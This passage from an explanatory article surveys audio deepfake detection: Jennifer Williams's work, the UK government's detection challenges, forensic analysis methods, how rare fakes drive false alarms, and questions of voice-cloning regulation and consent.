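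The choice of genuine recordings will affect how much the result means. Caine's film career spans decades, and if the real clips come from old soundtracks, listeners might use a shortcut of their own and identify them by the sound quality or by his age. Even with well-matched clips, a test with one actor and one synthesis company cannot show how people would do with other familiar voices.

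## What government trials and Williams's own statements say about detection in use

Benchmark organisers know which recordings are fake, and participants in most listening experiments know that some are. Banks and police officers often know neither. The UK Home Office, the ministry in charge of policing, has run two trials meant to bring detection closer to real work, and Williams led a Southampton team in both.

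### The 2024 Deepfake Detection Challenge

The Home Office ran the first challenge with the science ministry, the Alan Turing Institute and the Accelerated Capability Environment (ACE), a government unit that brings in outside companies and academics. It covered fake media in general, not only audio. At the launch on 1 May 2024, the organisers posed five problems. *Launching the Deepfake Detection Challenge* (ACE, 2024) lists them as finding which parts of a file are fake, confirming where a file came from, using outside data, helping human examiners with software, and using "commonsense reasoning". In ASVspoof, by comparison, entrants submit only a score for each recording.

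Teams had eight weeks and a platform with about two million real and synthetic files. The organisers received 17 submissions and chose six teams, including Southampton's Safe and Sound, to demonstrate their ideas to more than 200 people in July. According to the UK government's *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public*, four of the six entries then went on to benchmark testing and user trials: those from Southampton, Frazer-Nash, Oxford Wave Research and Naimuri.

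It is safer to say that Southampton reached the last six of 17, and then the last four, than that it won. Williams's biography on an OECD events site, *Jennifer Williams*, calls the entry "winning", but the government named no winner. The Accelerated Capability Environment's *Innovative solutions unveiled at the Deepfake Detection Challenge Showcase* (2024) lists the six shortlisted teams without ranking them or mentioning a prize. "Winning" could mean that the organisers chose the entry for further testing, but they chose three others too.

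The published accounts include no error rates for any team and no description of how Southampton's entry works. The UK government describes the four entries as a mixture of existing products and early prototypes, but does not specify which were which. The organisers concluded that carefully chosen files were critical to progress and that a dataset closer to real operations would have helped. In a later project for the government's defence laboratory, ACE put less weight on volume and built a reusable "gold standard" dataset for testing detectors. That was probably a better use of effort than collecting another two million files, given how often detectors fail on unfamiliar synthesis systems and recording conditions.

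### The 2026 event

The second challenge combined benchmark testing with a four-day live event at Microsoft's London offices in late January 2026. Sixteen teams worked through five scenarios and received a new set of files for each at different times, according to Biometric Update's *New UK deepfake detection testing framework, challenge aim to meet crisis head-on*. The scenarios covered victim identification, election security, organised crime, impersonation and fraudulent documents. The teams had to sort real, fake and partly manipulated media under time pressure. The UK government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* puts attendance at more than 350, while ACE reported over 450.

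Williams's team worked closely with four forensic speech scientists from York, including Ben Gibb-Reid, her partner in the Michael Caine study. The York team was commended for explainability and collaboration. The University of York's *York forensic speech science team commended at Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2026) presents the partnership as showing that combining human analysis with software is effective, but gives no accuracy figures.

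To support that claim, the organisers would need to publish results on the same files for the analysts alone, the software alone and the two together. Combining them helps most when people and software make different mistakes, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. In the online game that Williams co-authored, players and RawNet2 mostly struggled with the same attacks. Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026), in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*, contrast this with a 2024 study by Warren and colleagues, in which people recognised real speech more reliably than several detectors did and caught some robotic-sounding fakes that the detectors missed.

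Even without error rates, a live trial can show whether a tool can handle unfamiliar files before a deadline, whether an investigator can use it, and which kinds of case no participant can solve. But to know how often the tool will be wrong, a police force would need the share of fakes it misses and the share of real recordings it flags as fake, at a threshold set in advance and broken down by scenario. The government may have reasons for withholding these figures, since a list of what each detector misses would also help criminals.

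A national evaluation framework, which the UK government announced in February 2026, may produce more systematic results. It tests detection tools on problems such as fraud and impersonation, and the government intends to use the results to set standards for industry. The work was still incomplete on 19 February, when the government published *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes*.

### Why courts and police need explanations

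A detector's score is hard to use as evidence because nobody can ask the detector how it reached that score. *SARA* (2026), a paper on detectors that explain their verdicts, argues that a bare label of "real" or "fake" is increasingly insufficient in legal proceedings. It cites the US federal rule on expert testimony and the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act, and concludes that forensic experts need step-by-step explanations that others can check.

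But an explanation alone is not enough. The detectors in that paper are language models that take in audio and write out their reasoning, and they can convincingly describe a sound that is not in the recording. The researchers therefore test both whether the models perceive the audio accurately and whether their verdicts are right. A court needs a method's known error rate as well as an explanation, because US judges can ask about it.

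False alarms matter in court as much as missed fakes. The University of York notes that growing awareness of deepfakes makes "it was a deepfake" a more plausible defence against a genuine recording. A detector that wrongly flagged the recording would support that defence, and the prosecution would need someone to explain why the software was wrong.

Forensic analysts do not yet have an established method for detecting audio deepfakes. *Developing a forensic methodology for deepfake audio detection*, by Bartle, Boyle and colleagues, describes a project by London's Metropolitan Police and the University of York to create one. The police made a large set of real recordings and of fakes produced with commercial voice-cloning and voice-conversion systems. In one part of the project, analysts adapt the methods they already use to judge whether two recordings come from the same speaker. This requires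 a known recording of the supposed speaker, which they compare with the disputed one by listening to vowels and consonants, pitch, voice quality, hesitations, pauses and breathing.

In the other part, researchers look for measurable signs of synthesis, such as unusual correlations within the signal, excessive smoothness, or regular patterns in what should be random noise. They plan to test the useful features on new recordings, then combine both kinds of analysis with the output of automatic detectors that the police are testing. An analyst could then report a score and also point to a particular vowel or breath in the recording. The paper describes a plan and some initial listening, so it does not yet show how accurate the combined method is.

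### How rare fakes produce false alarms

When fakes are rarer, a larger share of a detector's alarms are false, and fakes may be far rarer than the one call in twenty assumed for ASVspoof 5. Suppose a bank receives a million calls, of which 1,000 use a fake voice, and its detector is wrong 5% of the time on both real and fake speech. It would catch 950 fakes and miss 50, but it would also flag 49,950 of the 999,000 real calls. Fewer than 2% of its 50,900 alarms would be correct.

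The table repeats the calculation for lower error rates.

| Error rate on real and fake calls | Fakes caught | Real calls flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9.0% |
| 0.38% | 996 | 3,796 | 20.8% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 999 | 50.0% |

The 0.38% is the lowest equal error rate on the public ASVspoof 5 leaderboard in November 2026. Even if a detector did as well on telephone calls as on that benchmark, about four out of five alarms would be false. The 5% figure is not too pessimistic, because the best detector in the first round of the SAFE challenge wrongly flagged 5% to 8% of real recordings and missed far more than 5% of the fakes.

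The result depends heavily on the proportion of fakes, and one in a thousand calls is an assumption chosen for illustration. If police submit 1,000 disputed recordings and half are fake, the same detector, with its 5% error rate, would correctly flag 475 and wrongly flag 25. Its flags would be very useful for deciding what to investigate first, but one in 20 would be wrong, which is too many for a court to rely on a flag alone.

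A bank could respond to an alarm with another check, such as calling the customer back on a known number, rather than move the threshold and miss more fakes. With a detector that has a 5% error rate, the bank would make about 51,000 extra checks per million calls, most of them on genuine customers. These checks would be a nuisance, but much less harmful than locking those customers out of their accounts.

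### What Williams has said about cloning

Williams's public remarks are mostly about how easy cloning is and who consents to it, rather than how accurate detectors are. The longest are in an interview with Sean Riley for the podcast episode *AI & Audio*, recorded on 6 September 2023. She said one technique could clone a voice from only three to five seconds of speech. She said the result would probably get past some banks' security but probably not convince the person's mother, because individual mannerisms and hesitations are hard to copy. Simple sentences, though, were "absolutely possible". She thought YouTube probably had enough of her own voice for someone to clone it.

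Williams's estimate that a few seconds of speech are enough to clone a voice has held up. She repeated it in May 2024 in an interview for Newsround, the BBC's children's news programme, according to *BBC interview on deepfakes* (2024), a notice from CCAIS, a research programme she belongs to. BBC Newsround's *Deepfake technology* shows that Southampton researchers also made a fake video of the presenter for the programme, using clips of his voice and one picture of his face. By August 2026, a campaign group was saying that a convincing clone needed about three seconds of speech.

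The claim about mothers is harder to assess because nobody appears to have tested clones made from such short samples on the speakers' own parents. Williams could be right, since Lavan and colleagues note that people have detailed and robust memories of the voices of partners and friends. A clone that deceives a stranger may therefore not deceive someone who knows the speaker. However, all the voices in the experiment by Lavan and colleagues were unfamiliar to the listeners, as were those in the experiment by Barrington and colleagues, in which clones usually passed for the real speaker.

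Other evidence counts against relying on familiarity. In the small 2025 experiment with pairs of relatives and friends, participants found a cloned voice from a trusted number highly persuasive. Mannerisms may also offer less protection than Williams suggested. In the 2026 experiment with scam-call openings, listeners treated scripted pauses and filler words as signs of a real person. A scammer may therefore need only add plausible hesitations rather than copy those of the person being imitated. A short call for help also needs little more than the simple sentences Williams already thought possible.

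The Independent describes a woman who received a suspicious call and later told CBC News, "It was definitely my son's voice." She hung up and rang her son, who had not called her. This one case does not show how often clones deceive parents, or even that this caller used one. But if the caller did, the mother mistook a clone for her son's voice, contrary to Williams's expectation, and avoided the fraud by checking with him. Friends Against Scams, a UK campaign, now warns of calls in which a daughter's cloned voice asks for money and secrecy. Williams's remark was reasonable for the simplest clones of 2023, but families would be unwise to rely on it now.

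In a BBC interview in November 2024, Williams recommended checking sources with a method called SIFT, according to News in Levels' *Sir David Attenborough's AI voice clone* (2024), a summary for people learning English. The letters stand for stopping, investigating the source, finding better coverage and tracing a claim to its original context, none of which depends on recognising a voice. The interview concerned clones of the broadcaster David Attenborough, some of which read out political news. In Hiatt's *Attack of the David Attenborough AI clones*, she calls it "very concerning" that people could put words about war and politics into the mouth of someone the public trusts. She also said that anyone could make such a clone with tools freely available online.

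### Regulation and researchers' responsibilities

Asked in the 2023 podcast whether other people could use a reconstructed voice, Williams said that this area of audio AI was "not regulated". Taken literally, that was too broad, because defrauding someone with a cloned voice was already a crime, but UK law on using another person's reconstructed voice remained unclear. Fauve (2024), in *Sir David Attenborough's Voice and the Rise of AI Cloning*, explains that copyright may protect a recording without protecting the voice itself. A celebrity could sue someone for falsely implying an endorsement, but would have to show both a reputation and financial damage, which is harder for people who are not famous.

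The gap remained in August 2026, when more than 80 performers asked the prime minister to make voice a legally protected right, according to The News International's *Hollywood stars back UK campaign against AI voice cloning* (2026). The UK has made it a crime to create sexual deepfake images of adults without their consent, but that law applies to images, not voices.

CCAIS's *Understanding and Developing Trustworthy Audio* (2023), the page for a project by Williams and Sebastian Stein, warned that few international standards existed for preventing or detecting deepfakes. The project surveyed the public about their rights and aimed to inform regulators and standards organisations. Williams's University of Southampton staff profile, *Doctor Jennifer Williams*, describes her work as helping to ensure that audio technology is "fit for AI regulation".

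Williams also discussed researchers' duties in an online talk for the European Association for Biometrics on 13 May 2026. The talk covered dual-use research, which can help both defenders and attackers, and what institutions should do about it. Her field faces this problem in practice because researchers need convincing fakes to train and test detectors, and a study of how to spot fakes can help someone make better ones.

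### Synthetic speech with and without consent

Williams has repeatedly said that cloning can help people. In the podcast she said that some systems that restore patients' voices use the same algorithms as deepfakes. When the security company ValidSoft asked her about the Attenborough clones in November 2024, she told Fauve that "outright banning the entire scope of this technology" might not be the right approach, because it already helps people who have lost their voices.

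These remarks suggest, though she did not say so, that a detector can show that speech is synthetic but not that someone made or used it without consent. If a patient with a restored voice calls a bank, an accurate detector will flag the call. In the table of false alarms, that call would count as a fake correctly caught, yet blocking it would shut out a legitimate customer. The true share of alarms that identify fraud could therefore be even lower than the calculation suggests.

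Identifying the synthesis system also would not show whether a voice was used with permission. ElevenLabs made the licensed replica of Michael Caine and also restores the voices of people who have lost them through illness or injury, according to the University of York. Fauve's company thought the same firm's tools had probably produced some of the unauthorised Attenborough clips. All three uses could leave the same traces in the audio, so to tell them apart an investigator would need outside evidence, such as a licence, a medical record or the speaker's word.

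Consent given for one purpose may not cover another. Williams cited the actor Paul Walker, who died before finishing a film. She said the film-makers reconstructed his voice with his family's permission, but that nobody can know whether he would have agreed. She also thought that being able to recreate a dead relative's voice for conversation did not mean that anyone should.

Requiring a label on every synthetic voice would help listeners, but it could reveal the medical conditions of patients who use one to speak. Williams described a similar problem with medical devices that record conversations. Early results from her survey suggested that people minded being recorded less when they knew the device was medical, but telling them would reveal the user's condition. A person with a restored voice would also have to choose whether to disclose their condition at the start of every call.
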